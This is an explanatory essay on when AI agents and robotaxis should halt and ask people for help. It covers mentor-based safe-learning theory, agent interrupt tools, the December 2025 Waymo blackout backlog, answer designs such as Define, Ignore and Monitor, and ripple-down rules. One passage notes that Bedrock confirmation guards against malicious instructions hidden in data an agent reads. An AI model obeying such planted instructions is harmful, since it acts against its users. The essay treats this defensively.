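- For any algorithm whose expected rate of asking, E[Q]/*T*, approaches 0 as *T* grows, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1.
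- If the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class, there is an algorithm for which both the expected regret and E[Q]/*T* approach 0.

Both results assume that the mentor's actions carry over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor did in *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant *K* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

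To prove the negative result, Plaut and colleagues divide the range of situations into many narrow sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the answer in another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent then never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. It can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 steps. Because the sections are so narrow, each mistake carries only a tiny risk of catastrophe, on average 0.000025 if *K* is 1. But over 450,000 mistakes, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is always safe.

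The learnability condition rules out policies that vary this freely. Suppose the assistant knows that Lee accepts Zoom from anyone whose journey is longer than some number of hours, but doesn't know the number. A rule of this form can't allow Zoom for a three-hour journey and refuse it for a five-hour one, so if Lee says yes to a six-hour journey, the assistant knows he would say yes to any longer one.

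Learning theorists measure such limits by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the candidate policies can produce every combination of yes and no. It is 1 for Lee's travel rule, but it grows without limit in the construction with sections, because the answer in each section can be yes or no regardless of the others.

The positive result requires a finite VC dimension and situations that chance spreads out to some degree. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Even Lee's travel rule does not meet it, because an adversary could keep choosing journeys closer and closer to his cut-off.

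The algorithm behind the positive result has two parts. The first gives a weight to each policy the mentor might have, asks the mentor what to do at randomly chosen steps, and lowers the weight of any policy that would have acted differently. This limits the number of mistakes. The second makes the agent ask when its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Any mistake therefore happens close to a case in which the mentor did the same thing, which limits the harm.

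The total risk is at most the number of mistakes times the harm from each. Plaut and colleagues choose the permitted distance so that this product shrinks to zero as *T* grows. They also show that the second part doesn't ask too often, roughly because a bounded space can hold only a limited number of situations that are far apart.

The agent in that model only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to do useful work. Its actions now affect which situations come next, some changes can never be undone, and nobody resets the agent. The paper compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have collected on her own path from the same starting point. An agent that enters a trap at the first step therefore gets no credit for acting as well as it can from there.

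Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both approach zero. The main step is proving that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Its total shortfall is at most *T* + 1 times the guaranteed limit on its extra risk, summed over all steps.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The limit on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*m* + 1)/(2*m* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *m* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the limit at a million steps is about 3% of steps for one dimension and 53% for ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which they compare to a perfect detector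 of unfamiliar situations.

Both papers assume a mentor with a fixed policy, from a class that the agent knows in advance. She is always available and answers within the same step, so *d* in the asking rule is zero. She may make mistakes, but the guarantee only compares the agent's performance with hers, so it gives little protection if she is unsafe. Her policy also has an answer for every situation, whereas Lee may never have thought about Zoom. The results therefore apply best when someone already has a policy in mind and the agent doesn't yet know it.

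### Halting is itself an action

In models where a mentor answers within the same step, nothing can go wrong while the system waits, but in practice the world keeps changing. Tran may accept another invitation for the date Lee wanted, and a car that stops at a junction to ask for help becomes an obstacle.

Agent software deals with the part of the problem that lies inside the program. Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, has a typical mechanism, which Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes:

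1. The model calls a tool, which is a function that the developer has made available. The tool may run a command, or it may exist only to put a question with a few options to the user.
2. The tool raises an interrupt. The model's turn ends with the status "interrupted", and the application receives the tool's name and input, which it can show to a person.
3. Once the person has answered, the application resumes the turn. It either passes the answer back as the tool's result or runs the tool again, for example after an approval.
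4. Genkit checks the resumption against the session history. An answer must match a request that was really interrupted, and a tool that runs again must receive its original input unchanged. This stops someone from forging a reply or swapping an approved command for another.

A program can easily wait like this for days. But the check only protects the request and doesn't test whether it still makes sense. Suppose Lee takes two days to approve an email that offers Tran November 7, and Michael Chen accepts that date in the meantime. If the tool then runs with its original input, it will offer Tran a date that is no longer available. A developer can have the program check the calendar again before sending the email, but has to anticipate the problem. The mechanism also returns Lee's answer only to the turn that raised the question, so the developer needs more code to turn that answer into a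 rule.

Where a vehicle waits matters as much as how long it waits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car should count as highly automated only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a low-risk state while it waits for remote help. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In the asking rule, *d* therefore depends on what the system does while it waits, so a designer can reduce it without making anyone answer faster.

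### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. The cars' policy covered dark lights, so the messages were approval prompts. The blackout is evidence about the downsides of waiting and has little to do with policy gaps.

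Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and replies took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

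Over the eleven hours, the cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that not all of these were at dark lights, since the count also includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances, which fits the remaining 4%. (SFCTA also speaks of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, as only 829 cars were in the area.)

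Waymo said in a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings probably went well, but a few badly placed cars can do a lot of harm. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. This is consistent with a Waymo representative's earlier statement to the regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", which Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

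The cause was unclear at first. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the cars might have lost contact with the remote workers. Smith considered this possibility, and also whether the cars had rejected the advice they received or Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo said the spike in requests created a backlog. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

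The backlog is the most likely explanation, and it fits the hours of normal driving before 5 p.m. But this explanation relies largely on Waymo's own account, and at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo then made the cars more decisive. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small, and was now adapting them to its current size. By the end of January it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It had also added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often.

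A confirmation helps one car at one junction, so *n* in the asking rule is 0, while a single decision to mark a region affects thousands of crossings. The drawback is that cars now cross in some cases where they would previously have waited for a second opinion. Whether this makes the roads safer depends on how often the cars misjudge a dark junction, which Waymo's account of the outage does not report.

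Waymo later reported in *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) that about 70 remote-assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. If 70 had also been on duty during the blackout and all 829 cars had asked at once, each worker would have faced about 12 requests.

In normal conditions the ratio may be comfortable. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter from the same day that its average response time is "a matter of seconds" and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before a worker replies. Waymo bases its staffing on past requests by city and time of day and on projected trips. This works for a Friday evening but not for an event that makes hundreds of cars ask at once.

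Outsiders can't check how close to capacity the workers usually are. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to tell the city its ratio of remote workers to cars or when it would increase capacity.

### How a queue builds

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly a backlog of this kind can form. Suppose 50 responders each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they clear 100 requests a minute. Normally 60 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits for a free responder. Then a blackout raises arrivals to 160 a minute for 20 minutes, after which they return to 60. If the responders work in order of arrival, the queue develops like this:

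| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 1,200 | 12 minutes |
| 35 | 600 | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 0 | none |

During the surge, the queue grows by 60 requests a minute. It reaches 1,200 after 20 minutes, and the last request of the surge waits 12 minutes. After the surge, the responders can reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute, so they need another 30 minutes to clear it.

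A system with a fixed threshold for asking handles this badly. Suppose each confirmation prevents $4 of expected losses, attention costs $3 and each minute of delay costs $1. Without a queue, an answer takes 30 seconds and the total cost is $3.50, so asking is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once a request has to wait more than 30 seconds in the queue. That happens 50 seconds into the surge, when 50 requests are waiting. Cars that treat *d* as a constant would keep asking for the remaining 19 minutes.

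Even a car that takes its own wait into account would ask too often, because its question also delays everyone behind it. Each request takes 0.6 seconds of the team's capacity. A request at the start of the surge delays the roughly 5,000 that the team answers before the queue is empty, adding 50 minutes of waiting in total. The car's calculation includes only 30 seconds of a responder's attention and its own delay. A central system can correct for this by raising every car's threshold for asking as the queue grows. It can also prioritize cars that block others, as suggested by Smith's observation that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking other robotaxis.

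Merging duplicate requests would help more. If 60 of the 160 requests per minute repeated a question another car had already sent, answering each question only once would cut the load to 100 a minute, and no queue would form. Undefined cases are especially likely to produce duplicates, because one new event can put many people or machines in the same unforeseen position. If a rail strike begins on Monday, all of Lee's speakers may ask for Zoom that morning. One answer could cover them all, provided the assistant recognises that their emails raise the same question.

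## The three answers offered: define, ignore, monitor

Suppose the assistant has asked Lee about Tran's request, and he can answer by pressing Define, Ignore or Monitor. No published system seems to offer exactly these three answers, though parts of the scheme exist in security software and in tools for building AI agents. DoubleAgents comes closest, but it would let Lee type his answer freely.

An answer to a policy question can affect the halted action, the policy, the records, and whether the system asks again:

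| Answer | Halted action | Policy | Record | Does the question return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Follows the new rule | Gains or changes a rule | The rule and the case that led to it | Not for cases that the rule covers |
| Ignore | Not specified | Gains no rule on the subject | None required | No |
| Monitor | Not specified | Stays as it is for now | Every occurrence | Yes, at a later review |

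If Lee chooses Define and types "Zoom is allowed", the assistant accepts Tran's request, adds the rule and doesn't ask again when Michael Chen wants Zoom too. How broadly such a rule should apply is a separate problem. If he chooses Ignore, the assistant adds no rule and never asks him about Zoom again. If he chooses Monitor, the assistant lists Tran's request and any similar ones, and Lee uses the list to decide later.

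Ignore and Monitor don't settle what the assistant should write to Tran, and Define doesn't always settle it either. If Lee types "Zoom is allowed for a good reason", the policy has a new rule, but the assistant still can't tell whether Tran's reason is good enough.

### Three meanings of "ignore"

When Lee clicks Ignore, he could mean any of the following:

- Let it through. The assistant sends Tran whatever reply it thinks best.
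- Drop it. The assistant cancels the reply, and Tran hears nothing.
- Stop asking. Lee only wants the question off his screen, and the designer's default determines what happens to the reply.

Existing software uses "ignore" in different ways. In LangChain's *HumanInterruptConfig*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, "ignore" skips the current step. LangChain now marks the Python version as deprecated, and its newer documentation lists the options as approve, edit, reject and respond. "Reject" is a clearer word than "ignore" for cancelling an action.

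AppArmor, a security system for Linux computers, gives each program a profile that lists what the program may do. The manual for AppArmor's *aa-logprof* describes a tool that searches the system log for events that no profile covers and asks the administrator about each one. If a program tried to open a file, for example, the administrator can choose among these answers:

- Allow adds an entry that permits the access.
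- Deny adds a rule against it, which also stops AppArmor from logging further attempts.
- Ignore leaves the profile unchanged.

The tool reads events from the log after they have happened, so it cannot halt them. If the profile was in "complain" mode, AppArmor let the program go ahead, and if it was in the stricter "enforce" mode, AppArmor blocked it. Ignore leaves the gap in place, so the next attempt will have the same outcome and produce a new log entry, and the administrator will get the same question the next time she runs the tool. In AppArmor, Ignore therefore means roughly "not now", while Deny stops the questions.

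SELinux, another Linux security system, can use a "dontaudit" rule to deny an action without logging it. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that programs often probe for more access than they need, and these harmless attempts would otherwise fill the log. But if one of these denials causes a program to fail, the administrator may find nothing in the log to explain it.

If Ignore always has the same effect on the action, it amounts to a hidden rule. An assistant that accepts every Zoom request after Lee clicks Ignore behaves as if he had typed "Zoom is allowed", but the rule isn't on his list, so he can't find or change it. If the assistant makes a new guess each time, it may accept Tran's request and refuse Chen's. Either way, it has to store a description of the cases it shouldn't ask about, and Lee should be able to see and delete that description.

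The difference between the three meanings matters most when nobody can undo the result. Long and colleagues note that "you cannot unsend an email". If Lee meant "stop asking" and the assistant took this as permission, Tran now has a promise of a Zoom talk that would be embarrassing to withdraw. If he meant "let it through" and the assistant dropped the reply, Tran may accept another invitation for the same date.

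The ten people in the DoubleAgents user study were also more cautious about letting the system send emails than about letting it draft them. They rated their comfort with letting it draft emails at about 5.7 out of 7 before using it and nearly 6.8 after two sessions. For letting it both draft and send emails, the ratings were about 3 before and 4.3 after. The sample is small, and because all the participants used generative AI every day, other users might be even more reluctant.

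As a simple precaution, the button could state its effect, such as "Send this reply and don't ask again". The shorter label does little harm if the effect is easy to reverse, such as moving a draft to another folder.

### Two meanings of "monitor"

Monitor can mean that the assistant keeps a record while either proceeding with the action or holding it. In Tran's case, it could accept Zoom provisionally and note how the talk goes, or it could leave its reply to her unsent while it counts similar requests. If Tran gives her talk by video, Lee learns whether people attended and whether the discussion worked, whereas holding every such request tells him only how many speakers want Zoom.

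SELinux's permissive mode is an example of letting actions proceed. According to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*, SELinux denies nothing in this mode and only logs messages, which administrators can use to find problems and improve the policy. A program that SELinux would have stopped at its first step can continue, so the log also shows problems at later steps.

But permissive mode applies to the whole system rather than to one gap, so it also lets through actions that administrators excluded on purpose. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* describes a narrower option, which makes a single process permissive and keeps the policy in force for everything else. For Lee, the equivalent would be to suspend judgement about Zoom while the assistant still follows his rules about dates and reminders.

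Creatio, a company that sells business software, offers a similar choice for AI agents. As Creatio's *Configure a Human-in-the-Loop policy* explains, an administrator describes in plain language which replies need human review, for example any reply that offers a customer a refund. A language model checks each draft against this description. The policy has three modes:

- Disabled: the software doesn't apply the policy.
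- Observe: the reply goes out at once, and the software records that it would have needed approval.
- Enforce: the agent pauses, and the reply goes out only if a reviewer approves it. If nobody decides in time, the agent doesn't send it.

Creatio recommends Enforce for actions that are hard to undo or carry business or compliance risk, and Observe for low-risk, internal or high-volume work. This is a good precedent for monitoring but not for finding gaps, because the policy triggers when a reply matches a description somebody wrote in advance, and nobody foresaw the undefined cases.

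A policy engine for AI agents from Amazon Web Services can produce either kind of monitoring. Each policy is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The engine evaluates every policy on each request but enforces only the ACTIVE ones, and it denies any request that no ACTIVE policy permits. If Lee added "Zoom is allowed" as a LOG_ONLY policy, the engine would block Tran's request and record that the trial policy would have permitted it. If an ACTIVE policy already allowed Zoom and Lee added a LOG_ONLY policy against it, the engine would allow Tran's request and record that the trial policy would have denied it. A designer who builds Monitor on such a feature needs to check whether the monitored requests will be blocked or allowed.

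Proceeding is risky if the action is irreversible. For example, a company that monitors twenty unusual refunds has already paid all twenty. Holding can be irreversible too, since Tran's date may pass or she may lose interest. Sometimes a smaller action avoids both problems. The assistant could tell Tran that Lee will confirm the format by Friday, which commits him to neither answer and gives her a reason to wait.

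### An end date, a threshold and an owner

Monitoring is supposed to lead to a decision. Creatio advises administrators to review the recorded cases on a dashboard before they switch a policy to Enforce, but it doesn't set a deadline. If nobody reviews them, the agent keeps sending replies as it would without the policy. Monitor then has the same effect as Ignore in the sense of "let it through", except that it still records the cases.

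To prevent this, the system could require three settings whenever someone chooses Monitor:

- An end date, on which the question returns whatever has happened.
- A threshold, such as a number of cases or an amount of money, which makes the question return earlier.
- An owner, a named person who receives the record and has to decide.

A threshold alone isn't enough, because the system may never reach it. Suppose Zoom requests arrive at random, on average once a month, and the question returns at the third request. Over a three-month seminar series, the number of requests follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, so the chance of fewer than three requests is

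e⁻³ × (1 + 3 + 3²/2) ≈ 0.42

In about two series out of five, Lee would never review the matter.

An end date alone has the opposite weakness. If a rail strike made ten speakers ask for Zoom on the same morning, the assistant would handle all ten provisionally and show Lee the result only weeks later. The owner matters because people change jobs. If Lee hands the seminar over to another student in January and the assistant still sends the record to Lee, the person now in charge won't know there is anything to decide.

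A threshold based on the number of cases also requires a log that counts them. SELinux's permissive mode logs each message only once, so an administrator can see that something happened but not how often. Creatio's Observe mode suits this better because one of its purposes is to measure how often a policy would trigger.

With the earlier figures, the assistant's guess has a 10% chance of causing a $50 error, so each provisional reply under Monitor costs $5 on average and three cost $15. If Lee had answered at once, with a 2% chance of being wrong, the three replies would have cost $3 on average. Clicking Monitor doesn't save much of his attention either, because he has already read the question. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile only if he expects to learn something worth more than the extra $12, for instance because he doesn't yet have a view and many more requests are likely.

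### Answers that the three options leave out

Lee might want to give at least four other answers.

He might want to refuse, perhaps because he can see that the drafted acceptance is wrong but doesn't know what the rule should be. To choose Define, he has to supply a rule, while Ignore and Monitor might both send the reply. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) find the same omission in an earlier catalogue by Andersen and Maalej, where no design lets a person abort a task without correcting it. They object that this in effect requires the person to be as good at the task as the machine, although recognising a mistake is often easier than fixing it.

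Lee might want to decide only this case. If Tran is recovering from an operation, he may accept Zoom for her without wanting the decision to apply to anyone else. Many existing tools support little more than such one-off decisions. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, a developer can require the user's consent for certain actions. The user sees the proposed action and chooses CONFIRM or DENY, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. AWS recommends this mainly to protect against malicious instructions hidden in data that an agent reads.

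Bedrock's other option, return of control, gives the user more control, letting them change the details of an action and add context before it happens, according to AWS News' *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025). The agent normally passes the details it has collected to a program that carries out the action. With return of control, it sends them to the developer's application instead, according to AWS's *Return control to the agent developer*.

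AWS demonstrates both options with an agent that helps employees request time off. Suppose an employee wants Monday to Wednesday off and the agent has written down Tuesday to Thursday. With user confirmation, she can only reject the request and try again, while with return of control she can correct the dates. But neither option settles whether new employees may take leave in their first month if the company has no rule about it. The developer could use the application to ask that question too, but would have to write the code that stores the answer as policy.

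Some systems offer an option between a single approval and a lasting rule. In Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a user can answer "trust", which approves the current use of a tool and extends that approval for the rest of the session.

Lee might want to pass the question on, because he runs the seminar but the department may decide whether he can record talks or use its video licence. In Han and colleagues' benchmark, the assistant can escalate a request to somebody with authority. Lee needs a way to do the same once the question reaches him. Creatio lets administrators choose in advance which team reviews a reply. The reviewer can then approve the reply, reject it and end the chat, send a replacement, or return it to the agent with instructions, but none of these options forwards the question to a colleague.

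Finally, he might want more facts, such as Tran's reason for preferring Zoom or whether the room's camera works. If the three buttons are his only choices, he may click Monitor when he just wants an answer to one question.

Adding four more buttons would make each question slower to read. A better design might be to ask about the present case and later cases separately, with a link for passing the question on or requesting facts:

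| What should happen to this request? | What should happen to later requests like it? |
|---|---|
| Carry out the proposed action | Do the same without asking |
| Change it first | Follow a rule that I will type |
| Drop it | Ask me each time |
| Hold it | Do the same for now and show me the list on a set date |

To accept Zoom for Tran alone, Lee would choose "carry out the proposed action" and "ask me each time". The form has no Ignore option because each combination of choices specifies what the assistant will do. The drawback is that Lee must make two decisions, and when he is in a hurry he may not think much about the one about later requests.

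### Choosing from a menu or adding something new

A menu restricts Lee to answers the designer thought of, while a text box lets him add something new. Chiodo and colleagues offer a formal way to compare how much different arrangements let a person contribute. They treat the person as the "oracle" in a model from the theory of computation, in which a program can stop at certain points, ask the oracle a question and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results.

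They distinguish three arrangements and illustrate them with a route planner for a driver:

- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver can accept or reject it.
- Endpoint action has exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the result. The planner shows several routes, and the driver picks one.
- Involved interaction has more than one real query and may have no fixed limit. The driver says that he wants to visit his sibling. The planner asks when he is leaving, what he needs to bring and who is coming along, and it may end up suggesting the train.

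(In "trivial monitoring", a person watches a machine. When Lee clicks Monitor, the machine watches for cases.)

The real-query test also shows when the choice between two buttons has no effect. If the assistant sends Tran the same email after Ignore and after Monitor, the choice makes no difference to her. It can still matter for later speakers, but only if Lee reviews the record and might change something as a result.

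The three arrangements don't correspond exactly to the difference between choosing from a menu and supplying new content, because a person could also type a free answer at the end of the process. Chiodo and colleagues also show that a designer could replace a fixed list of questions with one long menu of every combination of answers. The two-part form above is equivalent to a menu of 16 options, and 20 yes/no questions are equivalent to a menu of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The two versions are much the same to a computer, but a person who can answer 20 questions can't read a million options.

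The argument doesn't cover a conversation in which each answer determines the next question and nobody knows in advance how many questions there will be. Writing a rule can easily turn into such a conversation. For example, Lee might type "Zoom is fine if the speaker also meets the students online", an option the designer probably didn't put on any menu. The assistant could then ask whether the meeting has to be on the same day, a question that would have made no sense before his answer.

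AppArmor's tool offers a numbered list of suggested entries, and an administrator who doesn't like any of them can choose New and type her own. The tool then checks whether her entry matches the event that prompted the question, and she can correct it if it doesn't. An AI assistant could similarly apply Lee's new rule to Tran's request before saving the rule. For the rule "Zoom is allowed for a good reason", the check would show that Tran's request is still undecided, and the assistant could ask Lee what counts as a good reason while he is still thinking about it.

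Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because the person can use more of their own judgement and has more chances to notice a mistake. They acknowledge that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If Lee clicks CONFIRM on an email that offends Tran, his part in the mistake is clear. It is much harder to say which step caused the problem if Lee types a rule, the assistant rewords it, Lee answers two follow-up questions, and the assistant then emails Tran without showing Lee the message.

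## How one answer becomes a rule for later cases

Suppose Lee answers the question about Tran with "No video for this one." The assistant now knows what to write to her. It doesn't know what to write to the next speaker who asks, because Lee could have meant any of these:

- Never. He wants every speaker in the room.
- Not for large audiences. Tran will draw about 150 people, and he thinks video works badly in a full hall.
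- Not this term. The hall's camera is away for repair until January.

Suppose three more speakers then ask for Zoom. Michael Chen expects 15 people this autumn, Prof. Adrian Smith expects 200 next spring, and Sarah Malik, another PhD student, expects 15 next spring.

| What Lee meant | Chen (15 people, autumn) | Smith (200 people, spring) | Malik (15 people, spring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
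| Not for large audiences | Not covered | Refuse | Not covered |
| Not this term | Refuse | Not covered | Not covered |

Leaving a case uncovered is different from accepting it. If Lee rules out video for large audiences, he doesn't necessarily welcome it for small ones, although many people would assume he does.

Lee's one answer, to refuse Tran's request, fits many possible rules, because each fact about the request may or may not be part of the condition for refusal. With *k* yes/no facts, there are 2ᵏ such rules. Three facts (a large audience, an autumn date, a professor) give 8 rules, and ten facts give 1,024.

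The assistant can narrow this down by changing one fact at a time, for example asking "Would you also refuse if only 15 people were coming?" If the conditions only combine facts with "and", one question per fact is enough, so ten questions would identify one rule out of 1,024. Lee won't want to answer ten questions about Zoom, so the assistant should ask only about facts that are likely to differ in later requests. With the earlier figures, it should apply the rule to one more case without asking unless the chance that Lee would decide that case differently is above 18%.

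It would also help for the assistant to keep Lee's reason. The DoubleAgents user who insisted on a visit cited the size of the audience. Elsewhere, the paper says the system turns a preference for visits into a rule that remote participation is not preferred. That rule doesn't mention the audience. If both passages describe the same answer, the system has turned "not for large audiences" into something close to "never". Long and colleagues don't discuss this, and they didn't separately test the step that writes the rule.

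DoubleAgents also has a more cautious way of learning. When a user edits a plan, a language model instructed not to guess at motives writes a short note about what changed and at what stage. In the sample note, a user removes two people from a list of invitations and keeps others, including two faculty members. The system includes such notes in later prompts. This only postpones the guess, because the model that reads the note still has to judge whether the user kept those two for being on the faculty.

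### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues developed ripple-down rules from about 1990. The method grew out of their work on GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system (a program that applies a specialist's knowledge). According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, experts who maintained such systems justified their judgements but never explained how they reached them, and the justifications varied with the context. Similarly, Lee might mention the audience if the assistant has just compared Tran with Chen, and the camera if it has just asked about next term. The method therefore asks an expert only for a difference between two particular cases, not for a general rule.

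The rules form a tree, whose basic version *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes. It works as follows:

1. Every case starts at a default rule, which always applies.
2. The system checks the exceptions to that rule in order. If one applies, the system moves to it and checks its exceptions in turn.
3. When no further exception applies, the last rule that did apply gives the answer.
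4. If a person rejects the answer, she adds an exception to the rule that produced it. Her condition must be true of the new case and false of the earlier case stored with that rule.
5. The system stores the new case with the new exception.

Suppose that Lee's default rule is "ask Lee" and that the assistant turns his answer about Tran into the broadest rule, a refusal of all Zoom requests. When Chen asks, it drafts a refusal, and Lee objects. Chen's case differs from Tran's in the size of the audience and the speaker's rank. Lee chooses the audience, since a laptop is good enough for 15 people. He later objects to the refusal drafted for Smith, because the camera will be back by spring. The tree now looks like this:

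| Rule | Exception to | Condition | Answer | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Always | Ask Lee | none |
| 1 | 0 | The speaker wants to use Zoom | Insist on a visit | Tran (150 people, autumn) |
| 2 | 1 | Fewer than 30 people expected | Accept Zoom | Chen (15 people, autumn) |
| 3 | 1 | The talk is in spring or later | Accept Zoom | Smith (200 people, spring) |

Malik's request falls under rule 2, so the assistant accepts it without asking a question. The tree also shows that none of the three original readings was quite right. Lee objected only to large remote talks before the camera returns. He might not have been able to say this at the start.

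The default is "ask Lee", so a request for travel money still reaches him because no exception covers it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, from the same line of research, had a similar aim. It proposed that a system should itself recognise when a case is beyond its competence and request the missing knowledge.

The comparison in step 4 prevents a new exception from overturning the decision about Tran. But in the basic version, the system compares the new case with only one stored case. Suppose the assistant had earlier refused a student who expected 20 people, and Lee had been happy with that. The system would have stored nothing because Lee made no correction, and rule 2 would reverse the decision without warning. An assistant with a full log could rerun all past requests under the new rule and show Lee any whose outcomes would change.

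The best-known application was PEIRS, which added interpretive comments to chemical pathology reports. In nine months of operation it grew to over 950 rules, covering thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties and needed no programming skills, which is good evidence that an expert can keep adding rules while doing his normal job. The number of rules doesn't show how accurate the comments were.

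The method also relies on someone noticing the wrong answers. Lee corrected rule 1 because he saw the refusals before they went out. If the assistant had sent them itself, Chen would probably have booked a train ticket, and the rule would not have changed. The trees can also become hard to read. The example tree in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* nests exceptions five levels deep, so a reader can't understand a rule at the bottom without reading the four above it.

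### Asking where the rule fails

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose asking for exceptions before the system gets a case wrong. They argue that organisations write down when a rule holds but rarely record where it failed. Their method is called O-I-B-A-R, after its five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. One of their examples is about customer support:

- OPEN states a judgement and where it applies. When customers who are renewing a contract dispute a price, staff should acknowledge their feelings before discussing a solution.
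- IS gives a condition under which this works. The customer is upset and hasn't yet said what she wants.
- BUT describes a concrete failure. A customer kept asking for the amount of his refund and became more frustrated with each expression of sympathy.
- ACTION applies the rule to the next customer.
- RESULT records what happened.

Between BUT and ACTION, the analyst compares the success and the failure and identifies the one variable that changed, which here is the kind of response the customer needs. If several variables changed, the analyst splits the incident into several comparisons. The analyst then turns the variable into a question about the next customer, which here is whether she wants someone to listen or wants a figure. Li and Zhao call such a question a "suspension" while its answer is unknown. If no database or measurement can answer it, a person has to. The instruction "escalate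 complex cases" can then become "escalate when you can't tell what the customer needs", so the person knows what to decide.

The failure must be a real incident, because negating the rule, as in "It doesn't work if the customer isn't upset," adds no new variable.

The result of applying a rule can confirm it, show that a threshold should move, or reveal a missing variable. If a Zoom talk for 25 people goes badly because nobody can hear the questions, Lee may only need to lower his cut-off of 30. But if students complain that they never got to meet the speaker, no cut-off will solve the problem, and the rule needs a new condition.

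Li and Zhao also give a formula for how much a run of cases without surprises proves. If *T* independent cases in a row reveal no new variable, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next case reveals one is at most

1 − δ^(1/*T*)

A seminar series usually has 8 to 12 speakers per term, according to Long and colleagues. After 12 speakers without a surprise, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22. Lee could have a whole term without problems and still face up to a 22% chance that his rules don't cover something in the next request. The formula assumes that the kinds of requests stay the same and that people report failures.

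The paper contains no experiments, only hypotheses for others to test. It may also be least useful when a case is completely new. If Lee has never hosted a remote talk, he can't remember one that failed. He could imagine one, but then the rule would rest on his guess about what would go wrong.

### Learning from corrections

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, tested whether a language model can work out the general rule by itself. They compare the written policy, π_spec, with the policy that the organisation actually requires, π_req. Each returns "permit" or "deny" for an action *a* in a situation σ, and the gap between them is the set of cases in which they disagree:

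Gap = {(σ, *a*) : π_spec(σ, *a*) ≠ π_req(σ, *a*)}

This includes rules that are clear but wrong, such as the outdated seminar-room rule.

The test builds on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Some of the benchmark's official answers contradict the agent's policy text. Choi and colleagues treated those answers as the real requirements and found four gaps in the text. In one, the text offers compensation to passengers with a delayed flight who want to change or cancel their booking, but in the official answers, passengers who keep their booking also receive compensation.

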